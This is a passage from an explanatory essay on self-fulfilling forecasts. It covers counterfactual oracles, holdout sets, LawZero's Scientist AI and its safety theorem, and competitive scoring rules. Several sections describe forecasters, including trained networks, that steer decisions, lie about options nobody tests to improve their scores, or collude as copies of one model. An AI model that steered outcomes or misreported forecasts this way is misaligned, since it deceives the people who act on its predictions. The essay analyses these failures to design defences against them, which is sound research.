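Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. With training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. More training could not have helped, because the training data included no case in which publication affected profits.

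A variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides forecasts only inside the system's model of the world. People still receive every real forecast, but the answer then depends on how well the system models a world without one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that seem safe. This does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since people read each answer before the outcome, and a plain "yes" could start a bank run.

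### Which number a user needs

An auditor deciding whether to publish needs both 0.3 and 0.34, because the difference is the effect of publication. A lender who has seen the published forecast and wants to know how many such firms will fail needs only 0.34.

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient usually needs to know the patient's risk without that treatment. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) describe a person whose risk is 50 per cent untreated and 10 per cent treated, with doctors treating in proportion to a risk score. If developers keep retraining the score, it might settle at 30 per cent, which would be accurate but would prompt milder treatment than a 50 per cent risk calls for.

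Hidden cases show the risk under ordinary practice, which differs from the risk if nobody acts. The lenders in the worked example sometimes withdraw even without a forecast. Once they are used to seeing forecasts, they may also react when one is missing. If they took a missing forecast as bad news and withdrew with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25, the hidden cases would show a risk of 0.42, and the oracle would report that as the baseline.

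Some questions also have no useful answer when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer only if somebody tries the treatment without seeing the forecast. It cannot learn what happens when people follow its advice, because it learns only from cases in which nobody saw the advice.

### The cost in data

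Suppose a regulator publishes forecasts for 1,000 firms but hides a random 5 per cent of them, and 2.5 per cent of firms fail each year. The 50 hidden firms form a holdout set, a group whose forecasts nobody uses. The regulator should expect about one failure a year among them (50 × 0.025 = 1.25), and there is a 28 per cent chance of none. If exactly one firm fails, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the baseline risk runs from about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. The model also has to learn which kinds of firm are in danger, and it can learn almost nothing about that from one failure.

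Estimating the average baseline risk to within half a percentage point would take about 3,750 hidden firms, or 75,000 firms in total. Detecting that publication raises the failure rate from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent would take more than 2,000 hidden firms, or more than 40,000 in total.

Withholding warnings only at weak firms would be more efficient. Papakostas and colleagues' bankruptcy data contain 1,535 going-concern opinions. If a tenth of these had been withheld at random, and the opinions made no difference to bankruptcy, about 28 of the 154 firms that received no warning would have gone bankrupt. Comparing those firms with the ones that did receive warnings would measure the inducement effect to within six or seven percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an effect of ten points but not one of less than a point, and the sensitivity analysis left both possible.

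The draw would come after the auditor's decision, so auditors' private information would be the same on average in both groups. This would solve the identification problem that the matching studies could not solve. But auditors could hardly agree to it, because lenders and shareholders rely on them to report serious doubts.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large a holdout set should be when developers use it to update a medical score. If N is the number of people and n the number held out, the total cost is

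k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score and k₂(n) is the cost for a person whose score comes from n hidden cases. A larger holdout makes the score better for everyone else, but more people go without it.

In an invented example, 100,000 people each have a 2.5 per cent chance of getting an illness if no score is used, and a 2 per cent chance if a perfectly accurate one is. A score trained on n hidden people adds 2/n to the 2 per cent chance.

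| People held out | Cases among them | Cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 2,178 | 2,203 |
| 6,300 | 158 | 1,904 | 2,061 |
| 30,000 | 750 | 1,405 | 2,155 |

The best holdout size here is about 6,300. When a score's error shrinks in this way, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many people would need a holdout only about twice as large. A holdout is therefore much more practical for a large health system than for a regulator with 1,000 firms.

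Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They estimated that the best holdout size for 400,000 pregnancies over five years was 10,271, or about 2.6 per cent. More than 200 of those women would develop the condition, which is enough to learn from. The researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data designed to resemble it, so the figure is only a rough guide.

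### Whether withholding a warning can be fair

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that a holdout "appears ethically tenuous", but they argue that refusing to use one can be worse. As with the jobseekers' training course, a new score trained on women who took aspirin because of the old one would underestimate similar women's risk, and doctors might stop treating them. That error would affect the whole population, whereas a holdout confines any harm to the people in it. They make an exception where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, and they find holdouts easier to defend for minor conditions such as tooth decay.

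Whether hiding a forecast hurts anyone depends on what publishing it would have done. In the worked example, hiding the 0.3 forecast slightly protects the firm. Hiding the engineer's warning about the dam leaves its risk of failure at 70 per cent instead of 2 per cent, so hiding five such warnings would cause about three extra collapses. A developer who doesn't know whether publication helps or harms can defend choosing at random which forecasts to hide, as doctors defend a clinical trial. That defence fails for the dam, because everyone knows that repairs work.

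It also matters whether anyone knows about the danger. In the pre-eclampsia proposal, nobody calculates a score for the hidden patients, and doctors treat them under existing guidelines. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the forecast already exists, so a computer could be storing a warning of a 90 per cent risk that nobody has read. Developers could avoid this by saving each firm's data and running the model only after the outcome is known. They could also exempt the most dangerous cases from the draw, but the model would then have no hidden cases to learn from where its forecasts matter most.

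### Leaks and other forecasters

Suppose lenders find out one in ten of the hidden forecasts. The risk in supposedly hidden cases becomes

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 0.28 + 0.08p.

The forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is now about 0.286, although the resulting risk is 0.303. The leak has restored a small reward for making the outcome more predictable. Information can also leak without anyone seeing a hidden forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. They suggest that each doctor see only patients with scores or only patients without them.

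Other forecasters can cause more trouble than leaks. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn developers not to ask a second oracle a hidden question, because the first would then forecast a world where people read the second one's answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* notes that this could happen by accident if several groups ran their own oracles and drew their hidden cases separately.

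Suppose two companies each hide 5 per cent of their forecasts for firms like the one in the worked example, and lenders follow whichever forecast they can see. When the first company's forecast is hidden, the second's is usually public. If the second company forecasts p, the average risk in the first company's hidden cases is

0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 0.11 + 0.76p.

If both companies keep retraining on their hidden cases, both forecasts drift to about 0.46, close to the fixed point of 0.5. Both would stay at 0.3 if the companies used the same random draw to choose which cases to hide. Copies of a single model also need a shared draw, because publishing one copy's forecast reveals the other's.

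A random draw has one advantage over training on old records. Paul Christiano explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that any case may become a training case, and that the choice is made only after the system has answered. A system that cannot predict the draw therefore cannot limit its good behavior to the cases that will be scored. But the post on counterfactual oracles says it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as "safe and useful." Training might still produce a model that pursues something other than its score on the current question, such as its scores on later ones.

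### A predictor with no stake in events

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, wants to stop rewarding models for influencing events, without hiding any forecasts. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would learn from a set of records completed before training begins. The training method, called consequence-invariant training, never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its published predictions. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to include outcomes that occur after release in a larger data set for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

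That exception could bring back the drift towards 0.5 seen in ordinary retraining. If the later records listed which firms failed but not which forecasts their lenders had read, the new model would wrongly count the effect of the old forecasts as a higher baseline risk. The design allows for this by treating each published prediction as an event with its own effects, which works only if the records include those predictions.

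Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. If a relabelling of possible futures leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. If a forecaster publishes a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. A forecaster could therefore steer the marker to position 10 by predicting steps to the right whenever it was below 10 and steps to the left whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because any pull towards 10 must be matched by an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues say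 it is hard to test from a model's behaviour whether the model meets it.

Scientist AI would also have to learn about people without copying their goals. Its records would distinguish facts from claims, so "the auditor wrote that the firm may fail" and "the firm failed" would be separate entries. The model would have to explain why the auditor wrote the warning, and one possible explanation is that the firm was in danger. A model trained to continue human text learns to write what an auditor would write, including statements made to keep a client. Scientist AI would instead estimate whether the warning was true. It could also predict that a fraudulent manager would lie, without making false statements itself.

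*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The training target is the probability that follows from a neutral starting point and the fixed records, with no preference about what happens next.

### What the safety theorem covers

A model will only approximate that target, and the worry is that training might produce one whose errors happen to be dangerous. The main theorem limits the chance of this to

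C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For instance, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a few lines of algebra. The theorem's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. To argue that R is tiny, they use the argument about coordinated errors that Bengio illustrated with Go. In the paper's own example, a mental-health chatbot must get past a safety check 10,000 times, and they multiply the chances of the errors as if the errors were independent. But a single learned bias can cause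 thousands of errors in the same direction. The theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption the example gives little reason to think that R is small.

A simpler result covers the limit of unlimited computing power, where the model matches its target exactly. This result doesn't require C to be small, but it does require the target to be safe when people use its predictions, which Bengio and colleagues assume rather than prove.

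The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors, such as the two companies' forecasts above. The paper specifies what the system for separating facts from claims must achieve but does not give a finished method. It proposes tests that could refute the argument, such as training many models from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones, though failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

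One objection is that a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI would have to give reasons for its predictions in plain language, and that training would penalise inconsistent reasons. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some of that information may be impossible to put into words.

Another objection is that useful AI has to act, for example by running searches and experiments. The proposed answer is to put those actions in separate code that people can inspect, called the scaffold. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be technically sound in practice or arrive in time to matter. The published theorem doesn't settle this, because it excludes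 agents built on top of the predictor.

### Honest forecasts still have influence

Removing the reward for influence does not stop an honest published forecast from having influence. The lenders in the worked example react to the number they read, whatever training produced it.

Bengio and colleagues deal with this by querying the predictor about the effects of publishing different forecasts. For the firm in the worked example, it could report a 30 per cent risk if the system publishes nothing, 34 per cent if it publishes 0.3 and 50 per cent if it publishes 0.5. The scaffold, not the predictor, chooses what to release. It searches for a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after publication. If there are several, it can pick the least harmful by rules that people have audited. In the bank run with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it could publish 0.1.

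The firm in the worked example has only one fixed point, 0.5, and publishing it raises the risk of failure by 20 percentage points. A safety check, or guardrail, can block publication if the designers have listed the firm's failure as a harm. The guardrail compares the log-odds of the harm, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is its probability, with and without publication. Publishing raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 0, so the guardrail withholds the forecast if its limit on the increase is 0.85 or lower. If the limit is higher, or if nobody listed the firm's failure as a harm, the system publishes 0.5. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of training, but publishing the only accurate forecast for this firm is harmful.

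The engineer's dam has no fixed point, because a forecast above 0.5 leads to repairs and a 2 per cent risk, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 70 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to being correct. For the dam, that is 0.50, which is off by 0.20, while 0.51 is off by 0.49. The guardrail would allow 0.50, since publishing it is no more dangerous than publishing nothing, and the dam would go unrepaired. If the scaffold also compared the harm predicted under each forecast, it would publish a figure above 0.5. Its designers would then be choosing a forecast for its effect, which the proposal allows as long as the rule is explicit and audited.

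## Conditional forecasts and scoring rules that discourage influence

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each response that people might make. The dam's engineer could publish two forecasts: a 70 per cent risk if nobody repairs the dam and a 2 per cent risk if somebody does. Both are correct whatever the authorities decide, so she would not need to pick a single misleading number. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature projections under several air pollution scenarios.

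Conditional forecasts are also stable for the firm in the worked example, whose risk of failure is 0.9 if its lenders withdraw and 0.1 if they stay. Publishing a risk estimate changes how likely the lenders are to withdraw, but it doesn't change either of these conditional risks.

Conditional forecasts can also stop the drift caused by retraining. A developer who sorts the firm's records by what the lenders did will find failure rates of 90 and 10 per cent in every round. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining is enough to stop the drift, as long as each response has some chance of happening whatever the forecast.

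A stable forecast can still do harm. If publishing the two numbers makes lenders worry that others will withdraw, the probability of withdrawal might rise from 0.25 to 0.4. The firm's risk would then rise from its baseline of 0.3 to 0.42, even though both published numbers are correct.

### When a conditional forecast is stable

The forecast must affect the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on. Suppose the firm's customers read the forecast too. If the lenders stay, the firm fails with probability 0.1 if its customers stay as well and 0.5 if they leave. The customers leave with probability s, the published risk of failure if the lenders stay. That risk is therefore

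0.1 + 0.4s.

Publishing 0.1 raises it to 0.14, and the only accurate figure is one sixth. The forecaster is searching for a fixed point again.

She could instead condition on both groups' responses and publish four forecasts, one for each combination. This soon becomes impractical with more groups, because ten groups with two possible responses each would require 1,024 forecasts.

Hidden information can also make a conditional forecast unstable. Suppose lenders have heard that ten of a hundred firms have lost a major customer. If lenders withdraw from a firm, it fails with probability 0.99 if it is one of the ten and 0.89 otherwise. After a reassuring forecast, lenders withdraw only from the ten, and the expected failure rate among firms that lose their loans is 99 per cent. After an alarming forecast, they withdraw from all hundred, and the expected rate is 90 per cent. The forecast changes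 the failure rate after a withdrawal by changing which firms lose their loans.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which things affect which, but not how, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when neither problem can arise. A correct forecast may still exist by luck, as it does at one sixth in the customer example.

### Why a forecaster may still lie

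Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may do better with a false one. In the worked example, both honest forecasts have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer either response. For most firms, the two losses would differ, and the forecaster would have a reason to prefer the response with the lower loss.

Suppose a firm's only lender is a bank that wants it to survive and will stay or withdraw, whichever has the lower forecast risk of failure. The firm fails with probability 0.4 if the bank stays and 0.95 if it withdraws. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the bank stays and her expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. If she instead forecasts a 0.96 risk of failure if the bank stays, the bank withdraws. This lowers her expected loss to 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, but raises the firm's probability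 of failure from 0.4 to 0.95.

The 0.96 forecast is never tested, because the bank never stays. The forecasts that are tested are all honest, so the forecaster's record looks excellent. A smaller lie would be enough if withdrawing protected some of the bank's money. If the bank could recover half its loan by withdrawing, but would recover all or nothing by staying, it would withdraw whenever the forecast chance of losing the loan by staying was above 0.5.

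*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of intensive-care patients who have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Their outcomes are easier to predict without the care, so a forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 instead of 0.16. The forecaster therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would push the risk above 90 per cent, so that the patients don't receive it.

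The incentive sometimes benefits people. In the dam example, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.21 without repairs and about 0.02 with them, so an engineer who publishes a conditional forecast can expect a better score if the authorities repair the dam.

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising someone who always takes the best-looking option. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can make honesty about the chosen option strictly best without sometimes rewarding a lie about the other options. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they pay nothing extra when the firm survives.

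Boeken and colleagues extended this result to people who may react in any way, and found that even the forecast that gets tested can then be false. Suppose the bank withdraws only if the forecast risk after withdrawal is at least 0.99, because its insurer will compensate it only then. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.95, the bank stays and the loss is 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0.99, the bank withdraws and the loss is 0.04² + 0.0475, or about 0.049. The forecaster therefore does better by misstating the risk that people will observe. The theorem covers the Brier and logarithmic rules, and it holds even if every response always has some chance of happening.

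### Changing how one forecaster is scored

Researchers have proposed several ways around these results. The table compares three of them with the plain Brier loss for the bank that wants the firm to survive. Each figure is the forecaster's expected loss, so she prefers the lower one in each row.

| Scoring method | Honest forecasts | False forecast of 0.96 for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.05 |
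| Reweighted Brier loss, with some random decisions | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Brier loss, minus 1 if the firm survives | −0.36 | −0.003 |
| Estimated error only | 0 | 0 |

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed the reweighting in 2011. In this example, the bank takes the better-looking option 95 per cent of the time and the other option 5 per cent of the time. The scorer divides each loss by the chance of the option that the bank took, so a loss on the option with a 5 per cent chance is multiplied by twenty. On average, both forecasts carry the same weight whichever option the bank prefers. The false 0.96 is occasionally tested, and the forecaster loses more from it than she could gain.

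But the bank must actually follow the random draw, and withdrawing from five of every hundred firms that it should support would bankrupt nearly three more of them. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Making the bad option rarer protects more firms but requires more data. Boeken and colleagues add that if the scorer has to estimate these probabilities, it is unclear whether unbiased estimates of the weights exist. A regulator scoring forecasts that independent banks read would have this problem because it doesn't control what the banks do.

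In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead give the forecaster a stake in the decision-maker's success. Suppose a share pays $1 if the firm survives, and the bank offers her a hundred shares at prices rising from 1 cent to $1 in 1-cent steps. If the bank is going to stay, each share is worth 60 cents, so she buys the 60 cheapest and expects a profit of $17.70. If the bank is going to withdraw, each share is worth 5 cents, and the most she can expect to make is 10 cents. She therefore recommends staying, and the bank can infer the firm's chance of survival from the number of shares she buys.

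With very finely spaced prices, this is equivalent to the third row of the table, a Brier loss with a bonus of 1 for survival. If the firm survives with probability v, an honest forecaster's expected reward is

v − v(1 − v) = v²,

which always rises with v. A smaller bonus may not be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, she would prefer certain failure, which earns 0, to a 20 per cent chance of survival, which earns 0.1 − 0.16, or −0.06. Othman and Sandholm's result does not rule this method out, because the bonus treats survival and failure differently.

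Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that their method can give the forecaster a strict incentive to reveal the best option and its expected value to the decision-maker, but nothing more about what that option will lead to. If a firm could end in liquidation, a takeover or recovery, the shares would reveal how much the bank expects to get back but not how likely a takeover is. Any extra reward for predicting takeovers could lead the forecaster to recommend options that make takeovers easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that a small accuracy bonus is safe if the decision-maker knows a minimum amount by which the best option beats every other, and keeps the bonus below that amount.

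Someone also has to measure success. The bank can count its money, but a government deciding on a vaccination programme may struggle to put a value on every result. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that the outcome may also change what the decision-maker wants, or whether they can report those preferences honestly. A forecaster with shares in a firm also has a reason to keep the firm in business by any available means, not only by giving good advice. This incentive removes much of the appeal of using an AI system that only makes predictions.

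Some forecasters already have a stake in the decision, as auditors do when they could lose a client's fees. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers a company division that might misreport demand for certain products to attract research spending. The paper develops scoring rules that reward truthful forecasts even when the forecaster has such a stake.

### Scoring only the error

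Since steering pays by reducing the part of the Brier loss that comes from uncertainty, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an estimate of the forecast's squared error. If the forecaster gave the same forecast p for n similar firms whose lenders responded in the same way, and a share r of them failed, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance. If she forecast 0.4 for ten firms and four failed, her score is −0.24/9, or about −0.03. The number of failures would vary between groups of ten, but an honest forecaster's scores would average zero. Two firms per response are enough for the incentive to work, although scores from such small groups vary widely.

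The method can't score a forecast about a unique event, such as whether a particular war will break out. It also removes the reward for lying about an option nobody takes, but doesn't penalize the lie. Both figures in the last row of the table are zero, so a forecaster with any other reason to want the bank to withdraw could publish 0.96 without lowering their score.

This method can also score a single unconditional forecast if an accurate one exists. For the firm in the worked example, it would therefore reward the accurate but harmful forecast of 0.5.

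### Audits and steeper scoring rules

Audits make it possible to punish a dishonest forecast without waiting for the outcome. Chan suggests combining audits with a fixed payment, and gives the example of obtaining a financial institution's documents to check whether it misreported a figure. In principle, the same check could catch a dishonest forecast about an option that nobody took. It would work best where the forecaster has written down her real beliefs.

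Chan also compared how well three standard scoring rules limit misreporting when the auditor's penalties are finite. When outcomes moved towards the forecast, no single rule kept forecasts closest to the truth at every probability. When confident forecasts made outcomes less predictable, the logarithmic rule did worst. Someone who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast therefore has little basis for choosing among the three rules.

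Oesterheld and colleagues designed new scoring rules for single forecasts of yes-or-no events. Their rules make the gap between the forecaster's two possible scores grow with her forecast p, in proportion to e^(Kp) for a constant K. How much a small misreport lowers her expected score depends on how quickly this gap changes with p, and under these rules the gap always changes quickly relative to its size. If changing the forecast moves the event's probability by at most a fraction L of that change, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L/K.

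For the firm in the worked example, L is 0.8, so a K of 16 keeps the error within five percentage points. The penalty for a misreport of a given size is then about 14 times as large when the true risk is two thirds as when it is one half. Keeping the error within one point requires a K of 80, which makes the penalty about 600,000 times as large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a limit on the error has this kind of imbalance. A model trained with such a rule might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half.

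Accuracy alone would again lead to a forecast close to 0.5 for this firm. When there are several fixed points, rules of this kind favour either the highest or the lowest, and the designer can choose which. In the hypothetical bank run, a rule could therefore favour the 10 per cent forecast over the 90 per cent one. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can keep the error as small as the designer wants. When the forecaster has little influence, the remaining error is at least roughly proportional to that influence.

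### Making two forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, keeps the reward for accuracy but makes forecasters compete for it. Two forecasters each tell the bank the risk of staying and the risk of withdrawing. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster's loss is its own Brier loss minus its rival's, so the two losses always add up to zero. With more than two forecasters, each is scored against the average of the others.

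A forecaster no longer gains by steering the outcome, because an outcome that is easy for one forecaster to predict is easy for the other too. If both are honest, each has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 if the bank stays and 0.0475 if it withdraws, so the difference between their losses is zero in both cases.

The bank also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. The table shows what happens to one forecaster when the other is honest.

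| Forecast risk if the bank stays | Forecast risk if it withdraws | What the bank does | Expected loss in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (honest) | 0.95 (honest) | Stays | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 (honest) | Stays | 0.31 |
| 0.40 (honest) | 0.10 | Withdraws | 0.72 |

If a forecaster exaggerates the danger of staying, the bank still stays because it believes the rival's forecast of 0.40. The outcome then tests the exaggerated forecast, and the forecaster loses by its squared error, 0.56². If the forecaster instead makes withdrawal look safe, the bank withdraws, and the outcome tests that false forecast too.

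Both forecasters could also tell the same lie. If each put the risk of staying at 0.96, the bank would withdraw and neither would lose. But if either forecaster then switched to an honest 0.40, the bank would stay and that forecaster would win by 0.31. The shared lie is not an equilibrium, because either forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts.

Hudson proves that this holds generally if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would choose if they knew those probabilities too, and the forecasters are honest about that option. No other type of symmetric scoring rule has this property. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

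A decision-maker who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average all of them instead. With two forecasters, this also works if the decision-maker's preferences are suitably consistent. With three or more, the guarantee can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average enough to change the decision. It holds again if groups of forecasters can coordinate to expose the others.

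### Forecasts about options nobody takes

The contest discourages large lies about the rejected option, but it does not strictly reward honesty about it. Suppose withdrawing carried a 50 per cent risk, and one forecaster put it at 90 per cent. Its rival could forecast 39 per cent, just below the risk of staying, to persuade the bank to withdraw. The rival's squared error would be about 0.01 and the first forecaster's 0.16, so the rival would win. If the first forecaster had said 55 per cent instead, a rival forecasting 39 per cent would lose, so the bank might never find out that the 55 per cent forecast was wrong.

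The bank could get honest forecasts about more options by sometimes choosing at random among those it finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the bank to risk a disastrous option. Alternatively, the bank could always take an option on which the forecasters disagree. In theory, forecasters would then do strictly best by being honest about every option, but the method fails in practice because the slightest forecast error makes the choice essentially random.

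Options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not each dish, so the forecaster can still influence the result by affecting what the diner orders. Describing options in more detail reduces this influence but requires many more forecasts. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other, so 1,024 options require only ten comparisons.

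### Testing the contest

Hudson also tested this remedy in the experiments where a small neural network learned to steer a simulated decision-maker. The network competed against either an identical copy of itself or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of it. In both cases, the forecasts became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The training calculation still counted the forecasts' effect on the decision, so the competition had removed the benefit of steering.

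Hudson then retrained networks that had already learned to steer. Competing against a slightly different version reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward, which Hudson expected because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Hudson suggests that small differences between forecasts help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision-maker tests the disputed option.

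The contest may therefore be most useful for correcting a model that already steers outcomes, or for cases where developers can't remove every reward for influence. The results held up under several changes to the set-up, including a different scoring rule and more forecasters. But a randomly generated network determined the outcomes, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings with real data.

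### Unequal information and collusion

The theorem assumes that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose a bank can keep a loan, with a risk of 40 per cent that both forecasters know, or transfer it to another lender, with a true risk of 45 per cent. One forecaster knows the true risk of a transfer, but its rival believes it is 60 per cent. If the better-informed forecaster claims that the risk of a transfer is 39 per cent, the bank transfers the loan. Measured against the true risk, that forecaster's squared error is 0.0036 and its rival's is 0.0225, so it wins the contest by steering the bank to the worse option.

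Here the lie raises the firm's risk by only five points. A forecaster with a larger advantage could still benefit from a larger lie. Hudson is less concerned when both forecasters come from the same model, since they share most of their information, and the slightly different versions in the experiments did not become dishonest.

Using one model for both roles may make collusion easier, however. The two forecasters' combined score is always zero, so agreeing on a lie can't raise it, but can't lower it either. If the firm's failure served some other goal of both copies, each could put the risk of staying at 0.96. The only safeguard is that either copy could win by breaking the agreement, and copies that reason alike may predict that neither will.

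*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) argues that a system with no memory can play both roles without gaining an incentive to collude. This follows in the paper's model, where each forecaster cares only about its own reward, but it is less reassuring about a system that has acquired other goals.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Honest forecasts can mislead if they group the wrong outcomes together. Hudson and colleagues describe a company deciding whether to replace its software. The company values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0.

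| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

Given all four forecasts, the company keeps the old software. If the forecaster reports only one figure for "failure", and the company assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the new software appears better, at about 7.8 against 7.1. The company then switches to the new software, even though every published probability is correct.

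Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single forecaster choose the simplest list of outcomes that contains everything relevant. They again use a contest, in which one forecaster proposes a list and another may divide its categories further. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second forecaster wins and the first is penalized. Otherwise, simpler lists score better, so the first forecaster has reason to leave out only the details that wouldn't change the decision.

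They tested this by asking language models to choose software tests that would help another model judge which of two programs was better. When they simply asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for tests, it gave nearly 14 on average. Strongly worded requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but made the tests less useful to the judge. When they described the contest and asked the model to maximise its score, the judge made more accurate judgements from fewer tests than it did with the ordinary prompts.

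They also trained eight open models with the contest's rewards. Six learned to use fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate. This is evidence that competition can help a model select relevant information. It doesn't show whether competition prevents steering, because the models' choice of tests didn't change the bugs in the programs.

These contests also rely on a decision-maker who uses the forecasts in a predictable way. A single bank may do so, but when a firm has fifty lenders, no one decides for all of them whether to stay or withdraw. Each lender may want the others to stay and still withdraw for fear that they won't. So even if two honest forecasters told all fifty that the firm would probably survive if they stayed, the firm could still lose its loans.

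## How risk warnings are published, acted on and checked

Other safeguards change what happens to the forecast rather than changing the forecaster. Regulators can change how a warning is published, users can change how they respond to it, and both can check its effects.

### Publishing more than a yes or a no

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, asked Lord Sharman to lead an inquiry into warnings about company failure. The Sharman Inquiry's preliminary report, *Going Concern and Liquidity Risks* (2011), found that directors seldom disclosed dangers frankly until their company was in serious trouble. Some feared that a warning would become a self-fulfilling prophecy, while others were too optimistic or in denial. The inquiry's panel thought that a "binary disclosure model" made this fear worse. Some respondents believed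 that directors had to disclose doubts only when a company was close to collapse, and lenders who believe this will read any disclosure as a sign that collapse is near.

The panel's remedy was to make disclosure routine. Directors would explain every year how they had judged the company's prospects and what the main risks were. The auditor would state whether it had anything to add. Lenders who already knew about a company's weak points, such as a strict loan covenant, might then react more proportionately when its position worsened. Bank staff who handle troubled loans told the panel that a rescue is more likely when managers recognise trouble early, but that too much disclosure can lead others to withdraw their support.

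The final report kept the idea of a specific statement from the auditor about the directors' assessment, according to Accountancy Age's *Sharman hands auditors enhanced going concern role* (2012). The FRC's early proposals for putting this into practice drew heavy criticism, and in Accountancy Age's *FRC in danger of departing from Sharman recommendations*, a panel member warned that later proposals strayed from the panel's recommendations. Since 2014, the UK Corporate Governance Code has asked directors of listed companies for a viability statement as well as a going-concern statement. In the viability statement, directors say whether they reasonably expect the company to keep operating and paying its debts over a period that they choose and justify, often three years.

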